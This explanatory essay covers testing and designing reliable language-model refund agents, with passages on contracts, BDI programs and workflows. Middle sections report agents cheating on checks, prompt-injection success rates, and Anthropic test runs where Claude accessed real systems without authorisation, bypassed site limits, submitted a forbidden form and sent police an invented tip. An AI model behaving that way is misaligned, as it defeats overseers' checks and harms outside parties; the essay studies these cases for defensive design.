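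That may well happen, but their figures are mixed evidence for it. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than p^4 on tasks of that length. Correlation alone would also raise the success rate for a given number of errors, because when errors cluster in some runs, more of the other runs have none. For several models, the formula's prediction was far too high or far too low. The shop would do better to test whole refund cases, from the first message to the payment, than to multiply the success rates of its three agents.

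Missing runs can also easily bias a result. In the study's trial round, three models used up their free daily quota after the short tasks but before the long ones, which raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%. A test report should state how many of the planned runs finished.

### What a clean test permits

Suppose the shop runs 3,000 test requests and finds no breach of R1 or R2. The 95% upper bound on the breach rate after n clean runs is about 3/n, which was about 0.3% for the earlier 1,000 runs and is 0.1% here. At that rate, a business with 10,000 runs a day could still have ten breaches a day. If one of the 3,000 runs had broken a rule, the bound would be about 0.16%.

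Many shops would tolerate one breach a year. At 10,000 runs a day, the team would need about 11 million clean runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Khanal and colleagues paid half a US cent or less per run for their open-weight models, so 11 million runs might cost only around 50,000 dollars. Finding that many distinct, realistic refund requests would be much harder.

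The requests have to differ because the calculation assumes independent runs. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 300 requests repeated ten times each. If each request either always leads to a breach or never does, the repeats add no information. The bound is then based on 300 requests and is 1%, or 100 breaches a day.

The runs also have to give the agents a chance to break the rule. If only 5% of the test requests are for more than 200 euros, R1 applies in about 150 of the 3,000 runs. The test then shows only that the agents break R1 in fewer than 2% of large refunds. The shop should include far more large refunds in the test than it normally gets, and report the result for them separately.

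A second assumption is that conditions stay as they were in the test. If the team edits a prompt to fix a fault, or the model changes, the earlier runs describe a system that is no longer in use, and the count starts again from zero. New customers can also change the rate, even if the software stays the same. For instance, the shop might start selling to companies that return twenty items in one message, with several approvals for different amounts.

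Engineers in older fields handled this problem by defining reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. This requires a definition of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system, and limits on the conditions it will face. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these is settled for language-model agents. The shop can define failure more easily than most, since a trace shows exactly whether a payment broke R1. But it can't settle the distribution of demands, because customers may write whatever they like.

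A fraudster who rewords a message until it works breaks both assumptions, and may then repeat the wording or pass it on. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, but the security startup Gray Swan includes them in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attempts were independent, the Nemotron figure would correspond to a success rate of only about 17% for a single attack, so a shop that tried each attack once would underestimate its risk from a persistent fraudster.

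### Rates in tests and in operation

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat, meaning they pass a check without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day (report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

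Small rates do add up that way, but these figures shouldn't be multiplied by a company's daily traffic, because each depends on the scenarios tested as well as the model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate in the test, and the next lowest was 39%. Both tests are evidence that models differ greatly, but neither gives a rate for refunds, so the shop has to measure that with its own tools and requests.

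Anthropic's reviews of its own test runs show how rare a serious event can be. The company looked through 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). That is about one run in 23,500. At that rate, 3,000 independent runs would show no incident 88% of the time, while a company with 10,000 runs a day would see one about every two days. But these runs were far from independent, because the incidents depended on someone mistakenly leaving internet access on in an exercise that the model had been told was simulated.

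In October 2026 Anthropic reported more cases, from a wider review that included web tasks and its staff's own use of Claude. In most of them a model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form but not submit it, and it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page that never came. Anthropic judged the real-world harm minimal. A payment agent could make the same mistake with a "confirm refund" button.

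ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* notes that Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds to thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. Such behaviour can still go unnoticed, as when Haiku sent an invented tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police on July 18 and Anthropic discovered it only on September 28. Anthropic has since built tools to detect and block such actions, and they stopped every case in its report, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Because Anthropic already knew about those cases, this is weak evidence that the tools would stop new kinds. The company has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

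## Turning requirements into goals, scenarios and contracts

A test can only count failures that someone has defined. The shop's agents will soon meet cases that R1, R2 and R3 don't settle. If the bank rejects a payment, does a second attempt break R2? If the manager withdraws an approval before the money goes out, may the payment agent still rely on it? A language model that meets such a gap may guess, so the team should look for the gaps first. Researchers on multi-agent systems have had methods for this for more than twenty years, and others have recently proposed new ones for language-model agents.

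### Prometheus: from goals to agents

Lin Padgham and Michael Winikoff published a textbook on their design method, Prometheus, in 2004. They present it in *Prometheus* as a detailed method that covers development from start to finish. They worked on it for several years with the company Agent Oriented Software and taught it in industry workshops. Designers go through three phases and return to earlier ones as they learn more.

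In the first phase, system specification, developers write down the system's goals, the information it receives (its percepts) and the actions it can take. They also write scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of particular cases, and group related goals, percepts and actions into roles.

The shop's main goal is to settle every refund request. To do that, the system has to identify the order, confirm the return, obtain approval if the amount is above 200 euros, pay or refuse, and tell the customer. A scenario for the torn coat might run like this:

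1. Percept: a customer reports that the coat from order 4417 arrived torn, and asks for 260 euros.
2. Goal: identify the order and the buyer.
3. Percept: the warehouse scans the returned coat.
4. Action: ask the manager to approve 260 euros for order 4417.
5. Percept: the manager approves.
6. Action: pay 260 euros.
7. Percept: the bank confirms the payment.
8. Action: tell the customer.

The team would then vary the steps, for example by having the manager refuse or the coat never arrive. It could use these scenarios to define four roles, for customer contact, returns, approvals and payments.

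Prometheus includes crosschecks that find gaps in these descriptions, such as a percept that the bank can send but no role handles. Suppose the bank's system times out at step 7. The payment may or may not have gone through, and none of the goals covers this. The team should add a goal to find out what happened to the first payment before making another. Without it, an agent that retries after an error could break R2 while appearing to do its job well.

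In the second phase, architectural design, the designers group the roles into agent types. Winikoff's two criteria are low coupling, meaning that the groups depend little on each other, and high cohesion, meaning that the contents of each group belong together. Approvals and payments both need the order number and the exact amount, so the shop could give both roles to the payment agent. The manager would still decide whether to approve, and the agent would only request and look up the decision. Customer contact and returns use different information and go to the service and warehouse agents.

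The designers then turn each scenario into an interaction diagram, which shows the messages the agents exchange. They generalise these diagrams into protocols by adding the alternatives at each step.

In the third phase, detailed design, the designers describe each agent's internal capabilities, plans, events and data. This suits BDI agents, but the shop's payment agent would have a prompt and a set of tools instead of the library of prewritten plans that Prometheus calls for. The first two phases probably carry over better to such an agent, because they concern what the agents achieve and exchange, regardless of how they work internally.

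R1 and R2 also fit awkwardly because both are prohibitions, while goals and scenarios mostly describe what the system should bring about. The shop could make R1 a condition on the payment action, but it would need the same condition on store credit and any other way to get the money.

After the textbook came out, Khallouf and Winikoff (2009) wrote in *The goal-oriented design of agent systems* that no agent-oriented method yet offered a design process led by goals, and they refined Prometheus to provide one.

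### Stories for short development cycles

Many software teams work in cycles of a few weeks and start programming without a full set of design documents. They often write requirements as user stories, which state who wants something, what they want and why. *User and System Stories* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2021) adds system stories, which restate a user's wish from the viewpoint of part of the system. In its drone example, an operator wants to assign search areas so that the drones can find victims. In the matching system story, a drone explores its assigned area to identify victims.

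For R1, the user story might be "As the manager, I want to approve every refund above 200 euros before the shop pays it, so that I can stop false claims." The system story would be "As the payment agent, I look up an approval for this order and this amount before I pay more than 200 euros, so that I pay only what the manager approved." The second story specifies an agent, an action and the information the agent needs, so a developer can trace the requirement to the code that implements it.

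The evidence for the 2021 proposal is a feature comparison with related work and a preliminary user evaluation on a simple search-and-rescue simulation. *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2022) uses stories to test a simulation of how civilians behave in a bushfire emergency. The tests can show, for instance, that a story's trigger and preconditions occurred but the agent then did something else. They uncovered requirements that the simulation did not meet, although it was already in use. This is better evidence than most design methods have, but it comes from the method's inventors, who applied the method to a conventional agent program.

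### A contract for R1 and R2

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) starts from a problem that Prometheus was not designed for. Many changes to a language-model agent's behaviour come from outside the team, such as when a provider retires a model or a policy owner revises a rule. A team without a written specification discovers the change through a fault in production and patches the prompt, which may break something else.

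Song proposes a behaviour contract, a document that states what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must hold back for lack of evidence. The idea comes from Design by Contract, Bertrand Meyer's approach to ordinary software, in which each routine has conditions that must hold before and after it runs. In Song's version, the preconditions become authority and evidence, and the result becomes a set of acceptable outcomes. Each rule has a permanent number that tests, tools and monitoring refer to. The contract never mentions a tool or a prompt, so the team can replace either without rewriting the contract.

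A contract for the shop's payment decision might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to pay amount *a* as a refund on order *o* |
| Preconditions | The service agent has accepted the request, the customer is the buyer, and the warehouse has confirmed the return |
| Evidence for R1 | If *a* is above 200 euros: an approval for exactly *o* and *a* that the manager recorded and has not withdrawn |
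| Evidence for R2 | The complete list of refunds on *o*, including store credit and payments still in progress |
| Expected outcomes | Pay *a* once if all the evidence allows it. Refuse if *o* already has a refund. Ask the manager if a large refund has no approval. Hold the payment and tell a person if a lookup fails or its data are out of date |
| Prohibitions | Never accept a message as proof of approval, split a refund, or treat a failed lookup as an empty one |

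Writing the contract forces the owner to decide how to treat withdrawn approvals, which R1 leaves open. It also shows the team what data it needs. If the shop's database records which orders the manager has approved but not the amounts, nobody can check R1. Song recommends checking real records for such problems before anyone approves the contract.

The prohibition on failed lookups comes from Song's distinction between four outcomes: a lookup can return a value, find nothing, fail, or return out-of-date data. Programs often confuse finding nothing with failing. In the shop, this confusion matters more for R2 than for R1, because the agent must not pay if it finds no approval but may pay if it finds no earlier refunds. A program that treats a database timeout as an empty result would therefore still satisfy R1, but it could pay the same customer twice.

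Each rule then gets four kinds of scenario. In a nominal scenario for R1, the manager has approved 260 euros and the agent pays 260. A boundary scenario has an approval for 250. In a failure scenario, the approvals database is down and the customer presses for an answer. In an adversarial scenario, a customer claims that the manager agreed by telephone, then asks for two payments of 130. Each scenario sets out the situation, an opening message, a conversation plan and the expected outcome, and the team can generate many test cases from it. Song suggests starting with one contract and roughly 8 to 20 scenarios. Experts should also label a sample of real cases independently. If two of the shop's staff often disagree about whether a coat arrived torn, the rule is probably ambiguous and the contract needs review.

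For safety rules, every case must pass in all of its repeated runs, usually three to five. That is a sensible bar for release, but even if the runs were independent, twenty cases with five clean runs each would only put an upper bound of about 3% on the breach rate. Song therefore wants a program outside the model to enforce authority.

The paper's one executed example involves no language model. A small program had to allocate 600 kilowatts of demand between two data centres. One had 400 kilowatts available, and the record for the other was missing. The first version of the program replaced the missing value with zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version written to the contract reported insufficient evidence and named the missing site. When a record actually showed zero, both versions correctly reported the shortage. The example shows that a short test can catch a program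 that confuses missing data with zero, but careful programmers already write such tests.

The second example is about an agent that approves product reviews, and Song says its numbers are invented. An edit to the prompt raises the overall pass rate from 91% to 93.5%, but the agent now publishes personal data in 3 of 20 cases that it should have passed to a person. (The example's counts add up to 95.5%, not 93.5%.) The scenario is believable and a good argument for reporting results for each rule. It doesn't show how often contracts prevent such mistakes, and Song names a controlled study with a real model as the most important next step.

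### Settling requirements during the run

A contract can't cover everything customers will ask for. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering*, therefore move part of the requirements work to runtime, using a method they call Runtime Goal Refinement. As the agent splits an instruction into sub-goals, it must classify each as a "requirement" or an "expectation", terms borrowed from an older requirements method called KAOS. A requirement is clear enough to carry out, while an expectation needs the user's input because information is missing, no available tool fits, or several options remain. When the agent finds an expectation, it must stop and ask the user rather than guess.

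If a customer with two recent coat orders wrote "please refund the coat", the service agent would ask which one. Asking would help prevent a common kind of mistake, but it can't replace R1, because the customer who knows which coat is torn has no authority to approve a 260-euro refund. The agent can ask what the customer wants during the run, but the shop has to decide beforehand who may authorise what.

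Sun and colleagues built a phone assistant called Fairy on this and two other principles. They tested it with GPT-4o as the main model on 30 tasks in real apps, 20 of them of medium or high complexity. With vague instructions, Fairy met 80% of the users' requirements on the medium tasks and 71% on the complex ones, while the best of four other agents met 57% and 25%.

The comparison favours Fairy because it can ask the user questions and the other four agents could not. In one task, a simulated user wanted "some good hotels in London" and asked for a few of them to be sent to a friend. "Good" meant a rating of at least 8.5 and "a few" meant two, so the other agents had to guess both. When the researchers gave the best rival full instructions, it met 67% and 38% of the requirements, still well below Fairy's results with vague instructions. Most of Fairy's lead therefore probably came from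 other differences, such as its memory, its extra layer of planning or the way it reads the screen. The researchers did not test Fairy with only its ability to ask questions removed, and they used only six complex tasks.

### Well formed and wrong

Contracts and stories are written in prose, so someone has to translate R1 into an exact notation before a program can check it. Developers may want to automate this step with a language model, but the model may produce a formula that the computer accepts even though it means something different from the original rule.

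In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, R1 could read as follows for every order o and amount a:

G( pay(o, a) ∧ a > 200 → P approve(o, a) )

G means "at every point in the trace" and P means "at some earlier point". A plausible mistranslation is:

G( pay(o, a) ∧ a > 200 → P approve(any order, any amount) )

This version permits any large refund once the manager has approved something. The mistake is easy to make, because simple forms of temporal logic have no variables. A translator who uses them may reduce the rule to "no large payment without an earlier approval", which sounds right in English. Four short traces show how hard it is to notice:

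| Trace | R1 | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Manager approves 260 euros for order 4417; agent pays it | Met | Met |
| Agent pays 150 euros for order 4417 without approval | Met | Met |
| Agent pays 260 euros for order 4417; manager approves it afterwards | Broken | Broken |
| Manager approves 250 euros for order 4392; agent pays 260 for order 4417 | Broken | Met |

Only the last trace reveals the error. The wrong formula is weaker than R1, so every trace that meets R1 also meets the formula, and testing only correct behaviour would not expose the error. The shop should write traces that must fail, one for each detail of the rule, and a person should decide the right verdict for each trace before anyone runs the formula. The boundary and adversarial scenarios in the contract are a good source of these traces.

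*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck in verifying agents. If the formula that states a requirement is wrong, a checker can report no violation for an unsafe plan, which the review calls false assurance. Its main figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, the standard language for such problems. A typical problem is to rearrange a stack of blocks. Of GPT-4o's outputs, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% matched the problem in the text. Gemma 2 27B, the best model with extra training for the task, reached 34.2% on this last measure.

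These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Many of the errors also came from models adding object types that the benchmark's version of the problem did not use. Ignoring these additions raised accuracy considerably, so the 24.8% partly reflects how the models formatted their output rather than a failure to understand the text.

Newer models do much better on a related task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models released in 2025 on 90 goals written by employees of their company. People who did not know PDDL wrote more than half of the goals. The models translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. This task was easier than Planetarium's in one respect, because the models translated only the goal and were given the vocabulary for it. Comparing the two sets of results therefore doesn't measure progress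 directly. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found a similar improvement in planning itself. GPT-3.5 solved none of their 360 tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best conventional planner solved 234.

The remaining errors in the study by Balyo and colleagues should worry the shop. The available vocabulary could not express half of the 90 goals. The correct response was to say so, but each model produced a formula for two to four of those 45 goals instead. If the shop's vocabulary had a term for an approved order but none for the approved amount, a translator should report that it cannot express R1. A translator that made the same kind of error would leave out the amount and produce a formula that looked complete.

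Dantas and colleagues report that having the model ask about unclear points reduces such errors, as does breaking a requirement into smaller parts, but neither eliminates them. They rate the certainty of most of their field's main findings as very low, because each is based on one or two studies in narrow settings. The shop doesn't need to rely on these methods for its three rules, because a developer can write the formulas by hand or check a model's draft line by line. Automatic translation matters more to a bank with thousands of pages of policy, which could not check every formula that closely.

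### The record of multi-agent methods

Agentis Software's claim of 350% higher productivity is weaker than it sounds because it relies on a comparison with an estimate. For one project, the company's staff reported 2.11 function points, a measure of how much a program does, against an expected 0.45. No second team built the same system in another way for comparison.

Industrial use of multi-agent methods is limited. Winikoff points to applications in production scheduling, energy, transport and disaster relief, and to the software that planned activities aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. These examples show that agents can do real work, but not that Prometheus or a similar method helped anyone build them. Winikoff's reading list includes surveys of applications, such as *Fantastic MASs and Where to Find Them* (2023), on multi-agent systems (MASs).

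Researchers have long known about this. In 2012, a group met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss how to engineer multi-agent systems. Rodriguez and colleagues write in their 2025 workshop roadmap that several of the problems noted then are still open. The field still needs clear quality standards for building and maintaining large systems, and lessons from real applications built with its own technology instead of general-purpose languages.

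Sun and colleagues argue that the older methods cannot work for language-model agents. Designers had to model every goal in advance, so a system for ordering meals would fail when a customer asked for a gift card. They say that forcing a language model into such a structure stifles its autonomy. They are right that nobody can list every request, and this counts against the plan libraries of detailed design. The objection is much weaker against R1, which the shop knows in advance and doesn't want an agent to reinterpret. Their own method also keeps much of the older approach, including how it splits goals and assigns each to an agent.

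Multi-agent researchers reply that their field offers tested methods for coordinating agents, a long tradition of formal verification, and lightweight BDI agents for places where a large model is impractical. Few of them now propose doing without language models. Winikoff quotes a community report on how the field's concepts could make language-model agents more reliable and how language models could make the field's tools easier to use. This programme is reasonable, but its benefits have not yet been demonstrated. The field could strengthen its case by having several teams build the same refund system, half of them using Prometheus or system stories, and counting the requirements that each finished system breaks.

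## Deciding which choices the language model makes

The behaviour contract fixes when the shop may pay a refund, but not whether the language model or an ordinary program makes that decision. In the plain agent loop, the model decides, whereas in the BDI languages of multi-agent engineering, programmers write every plan beforehand and the agent only selects among them. Researchers built and tested several intermediate designs in 2025 and 2026.

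### How a BDI agent chooses a plan

*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle in which a BDI agent works. The cycle starts with an event, such as a new message or goal. The agent searches its library for relevant plans, which are the ones a programmer wrote for that event. It tests each plan's context condition against its beliefs, adopts one of the plans whose condition holds, and carries out the steps in order. A step may be an action or a smaller goal, and for a smaller goal the agent searches the library again. If a step fails, the agent tries another plan whose condition holds at that moment.

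Winikoff gives the example of an agent that wants to get home in the rain. Its walking plan requires dry weather, so it adopts a plan to take the bus. At the station it finds that no bus is due soon, and the plan fails. The rain has stopped by then, so the agent walks. This sequence follows from four short plans and their conditions, and no programmer wrote it out.

Anand Rao designed AgentSpeak, a language for such agents, in 1996. Jomi Hübner and Rafael Bordini later developed Jason, its best-known implementation. In Jason, the shop's payment agent might contain these plans:

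```
// Large refund, approved: pay and record it
+!refund(O, A) : A > 200 & approved(O, A)[source(manager)] & not refunded(O)
   <- pay(O, A);
      +refunded(O).
```

// Large refund, not approved: ask the manager
+!refund(O, A) : A > 200 & not approved(O, A)[source(manager)]
   <- .send(manager, achieve, decide(O, A)).

// Small refund: pay and record it
+!refund(O, A) : A <= 200 & not refunded(O)
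   <- pay(O, A);
      +refunded(O).

// An approval arrives: try the refund again
+approved(O, A)[source(manager)]
   <- !refund(O, A).
```

O and A stand for an order and an amount. Each plan begins with its event, followed by a colon, the context condition, an arrow and the steps. The example leaves out the checks on the buyer and the returned goods. When the service agent asks for 260 euros on order 4417, only the plan for asking the manager applies. The manager's approval adds a belief, and this addition is an event that triggers the last plan. That plan sets the goal again, and this time the agent pays.

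In Jason, the programmer writes another plan to handle a failed step, and Jason does not switch to a different plan automatically. This is useful here because a second payment attempt after a bank timeout could break R2.

### Arguing for R1 from the program text

An engineer can argue for R1 by reading this program. Money leaves the shop only through the action `pay`, which appears in two plans. One applies only to amounts up to 200 euros, and the other only if the agent believes that the manager approved that exact order and amount. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando explain in *Let Me Talk to You!* that when a Jason agent receives a "tell" message, it adds the content to its beliefs and tags it with the sender's name. So if nobody else can send messages in the manager's name, and no plan itself creates a belief that the manager approved an order, the agent will not pay 260 euros for order 4417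 before the manager has approved it.

This reasoning requires each line to have an exact meaning, so it would not work if the same rules were written in a prompt. According to *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011), Jason has formal semantics for most of its essential features, so engineers can also automate the reasoning with model checking.

The program does not guarantee R2, although it seems to. A BDI agent can pursue several goals at once and switch between them. If a customer submits the same 150-euro request twice, the agent may check the conditions for both requests before recording either payment, and then pay twice. It would be safer for the payment service to reject a second refund on the same order.

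The argument for R1 can also fail, for instance when a belief is out of date. Jason tests the condition when the agent adopts the plan, not before each later step. If a programmer inserts a step that waits a day for the warehouse, the manager may have withdrawn the approval by the time the agent pays. The argument for R2 can similarly fail when a belief is missing. In Jason, `not refunded(O)` holds whenever the agent has no record of a refund, even if that is because a lookup failed. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) uses a rule language, FrameX, that can avoid this. In FrameX's open-world mode, a missing fact counts as unknown unless the programmer has declared records of that kind complete.

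The argument also fails if there is a second way to reach the money. Store credit is an obvious example. A less obvious one is Jason's "tellHow" message type, which adds a new plan to a running agent. Gatti and colleagues use it to teach existing agents to converse without changing their source code. A plan added this way could call `pay` without any condition, and an engineer who had read the source would not have seen it. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that adding plans at runtime may raise security concerns.

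Conditions can also be wrong. In the short program that Dam and colleagues print, one plan requires a belief named `project_repo`, but the matching belief in the agent's list is named `project_url`, so the plan as printed could never run. That mistake would only make the agent idle. But if the payment plan tested `approved(O, _)`, where the underscore stands for any amount, the agent would pay 260 euros on an approval for 250.

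Another plan in the same program uses a language model, as part of its condition, to check whether a coding task is feasible. *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes NatBDI, in which a language model evaluates the context condition of every plan. This suits vague conditions, such as whether a coat looks torn. But if the payment plan used a model to check whether the manager had approved, nobody could argue from the program text that R1 holds.

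### Four divisions of labour

Besides a free agent or a pure BDI program, the shop could use a fixed workflow that calls a model at certain steps, or combine a model with a program that makes the final decision.

| Division | What a builder can guarantee | Flexibility lost | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses every action | Only what the tools themselves enforce | None | The builder, in a prompt |
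| A fixed workflow calls the model at set points | The order of the steps, such as approval before payment | Requests that fit no branch fail or go to a person | Developers and the staff who own the process |
| A BDI program decides and the model interprets language | Which plans can run on given beliefs, but not that the model understood the customer | Requests without a plan fail, though the agent can switch between plans | Agent programmers |
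| The model proposes and a program accepts or rejects | No action runs that the rules forbid | Forbidden actions, and any that the rules reject by mistake | Whoever is responsible for the risky actions |

All the guarantees assume that the agents have no other route to the tools.

### Fixed workflows against free agents

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had chosen a fixed workflow. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) gives the usual reasons. When a task's stages are stable and known in advance, a fixed workflow produces less variable results and makes faults and costs easier to control.

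Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, tested whether workflows also make agents more accurate. They gave two agents the same customer-service procedures. One agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. For the other, a program tracked the current step, gave the model only that step's instructions and tools, and chose the next step from the result. The test used 703 simulated conversations, and a conversation scored zero if the agent left out, added or misordered a single tool call. GPT-4o scored 0.56 with the whole procedure in its prompt and 0.72 with the program.

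Almost all of that gain came from conversations in which something went wrong. When the customer had all the information and every tool worked, GPT-4o scored 0.87 with either design. When a tool failed, it scored 0.86 with the program but 0.51 with the long prompt, because the agent often continued despite the failure. The shop should therefore test what its agents do when the returns database is down.

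The models in this test are old, and the researchers work for Observe.AI, which runs the program-controlled design on more than 6,000 customer calls a day. With both designs, a model sometimes copied an example value from a tool's description, such as a credit score of 700, instead of using the customer's actual score of 720. A payment agent could get an amount wrong in the same way.

In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) used a newer model, GPT 5.4, and found that the benefit depends on the procedure. In their system, a second model compares the conversation with a graph of the required steps and gives the agent its next step. They tested it on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all four runs rose from 19% to 61% in telecom and from 46% to 62% in airline, and hardly changed in retail. More than half of the telecom policy's requirements prescribe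 an order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two policies.

Giving the agent the workflow was not enough by itself. When Kang and colleagues put the same graph in the agent's prompt, without anything outside the agent tracking its progress, the telecom results improved only slightly and the retail results got worse.

PolicyGuide gives no guarantee, however. It blocks the first unauthorised change an agent attempts after each customer message, but allows it if the agent immediately tries again. That is too weak for R1, where the block would have to apply every time.

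A long procedure is another reason to take control away from the model. Handschuh and colleagues wrote artificial intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions and tested two designs on them. In the first, a model applied all the rules itself. In the second, a rule engine chose each question and drew the conclusions, while the model phrased the questions and judged whether the replies answered them. The design with the rule engine was right in all 770 runs. The model alone was right in at least 58 of 60 runs at each length up to 48 questions, but in only 39 of 60 with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. Of its 50 errors at those two longer lengths, 45 were unsafe.

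The hybrid of rule engine and model was not always more accurate than the model alone. On simulated calls to a medical triage line, the model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and the hybrid in 243. The researchers traced the hybrid's errors to the model that judged the callers' answers. After they corrected this, the two designs were about equally accurate.

The main reason to use a fixed workflow here is that the payment rules have to hold even when a customer tries to get around them. Accuracy is a weaker reason, because the shop has three rules and perhaps ten steps, and a good current model would probably follow that procedure about as accurately as a workflow in ordinary cases.

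A fixed path also doesn't make the work at each step correct. Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, wrote the path in source code and called the model only for limited subtasks. Their system still failed almost two thirds of its test, though its 35.6% pass rate was nearly double the 18% of the best earlier system with the same model.

### The model as interpreter

ChatBDI, built by Gatti and colleagues, leaves all decisions to a Jason program and uses a language model to translate between people and agents. It first collects the terms that appear in an agent's beliefs and plans. When a person writes a message, ChatBDI finds the term closest in meaning. The model then classifies the message as a statement, a question or a request, and fills in the details. If no term is close enough, the person receives a reply saying that the agent did not understand.

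The researchers tested the translation on sentences from ten domains, using small models on a laptop. ChatBDI found the right term for 83% of sentences. On average, the models identified the type of message 64% of the time, though the best model exceeded 90%. They produced exactly the right content 25% of the time on average, and got both right in only 17.5% of cases. Some failures were just wrong capitals or quotation marks. Larger models would probably do much better, since those Balyo and colleagues tested on a related task translated more than 90% of goals correctly.

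The remaining errors could still matter. In one example from Gatti and colleagues, the model mistook a question containing the word "tell" for a statement. In the shop, a customer might write "Tell me, has the manager approved the 260 euros?", and the model might record that the manager has approved. The payment plan would ignore that belief as long as the belief carried the customer's name and not the manager's. The manager should also approve refunds by filling in a form, so that no model has to interpret the approval.

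*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) describes a similar division for public services. A rule engine controls the process and gives the model only the answers allowed at that point. Users can also pick an answer from a list, which leaves the model nothing to interpret. The paper names interpretation as the main remaining risk.

Such combinations are rare so far. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which adds model calls to the agent language ASTRA, cites a survey that found little work on combining language models with traditional agent toolkits.

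### The model as proposer

A program can also let the model choose the action and then check the choice. Handschuh and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that has to tell an applicant which documents a master's programme requires. The prompt offers three actions: look up the requirements, finish, or send an offer of admission, which the rules forbid. If the model proposes an offer of admission, the program refuses and puts the reason in the next prompt. The program accepts "finish" as completing the task only if a lookup has succeeded, and it stops after four steps. The researchers ran the demonstration once and have not measured how well this design works.

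In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues let the model propose whole plans. When their agent has a goal but no plan for it, the agent sends the model its goals, beliefs and available actions, then adds the plans it gets back to its library. These plans may introduce new goals and beliefs but may use only actions the agent already has.

In the test, an agent with no plans had to find its way home on a grid with obstacles. The researchers ran it five times with each of four models. It got home in all five runs with GPT-4.1, in three with Claude 3.7, in two with DeepSeek V3 and in one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five runs each are too few to rank the models, but the generated plans often failed at this simple task.

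Restricting generated plans to known actions would not protect R1, because the payment agent already has the action `pay` and a generated plan could call it without a condition. A generated plan could also add a false approval to the agent's beliefs. The shop would need a program to reject any generated plan that contains an action that moves money or adds an approval. Generated plans could still set the goal `refund`, because that goal leads back to the handwritten plans and their conditions.

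### Unforeseen requests and better models

Sun and colleagues' objection to older design methods also applies to handwritten plans, and Ciatto and colleagues call it the main limitation of BDI agents. If nobody wrote a plan for exchanging the torn coat for a cheaper one and refunding the difference, the agent fails. The objection may also grow stronger, because models improve every few months, while a plan library improves only when someone edits it.

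Language models now plan better than multi-agent researchers have sometimes claimed. Winikoff listed "weak planning" among their faults in November 2025, citing a September 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 on PlanBench, a set of planning problems. In a newer test by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the best conventional planner. The block-stacking tasks in that test have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, so that Gemini could not rely on their meaning, it solved 231 of the 360 tasks instead of 245.

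Models are still uneven planners. Gemini solved 36 of the 45 tasks in Miconic, a domain about lifts, while the conventional planner solved all of them. Because a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid, Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validator, a program that accepts or rejects it.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops, branches and stopping conditions belong in code however capable models become, because sampling cannot guarantee that they run exactly as specified. The paper is right that sampling can't guarantee this, but most steps don't need a guarantee. If the service agent looks up an order twice or asks its questions in an odd sequence, the shop loses very little.

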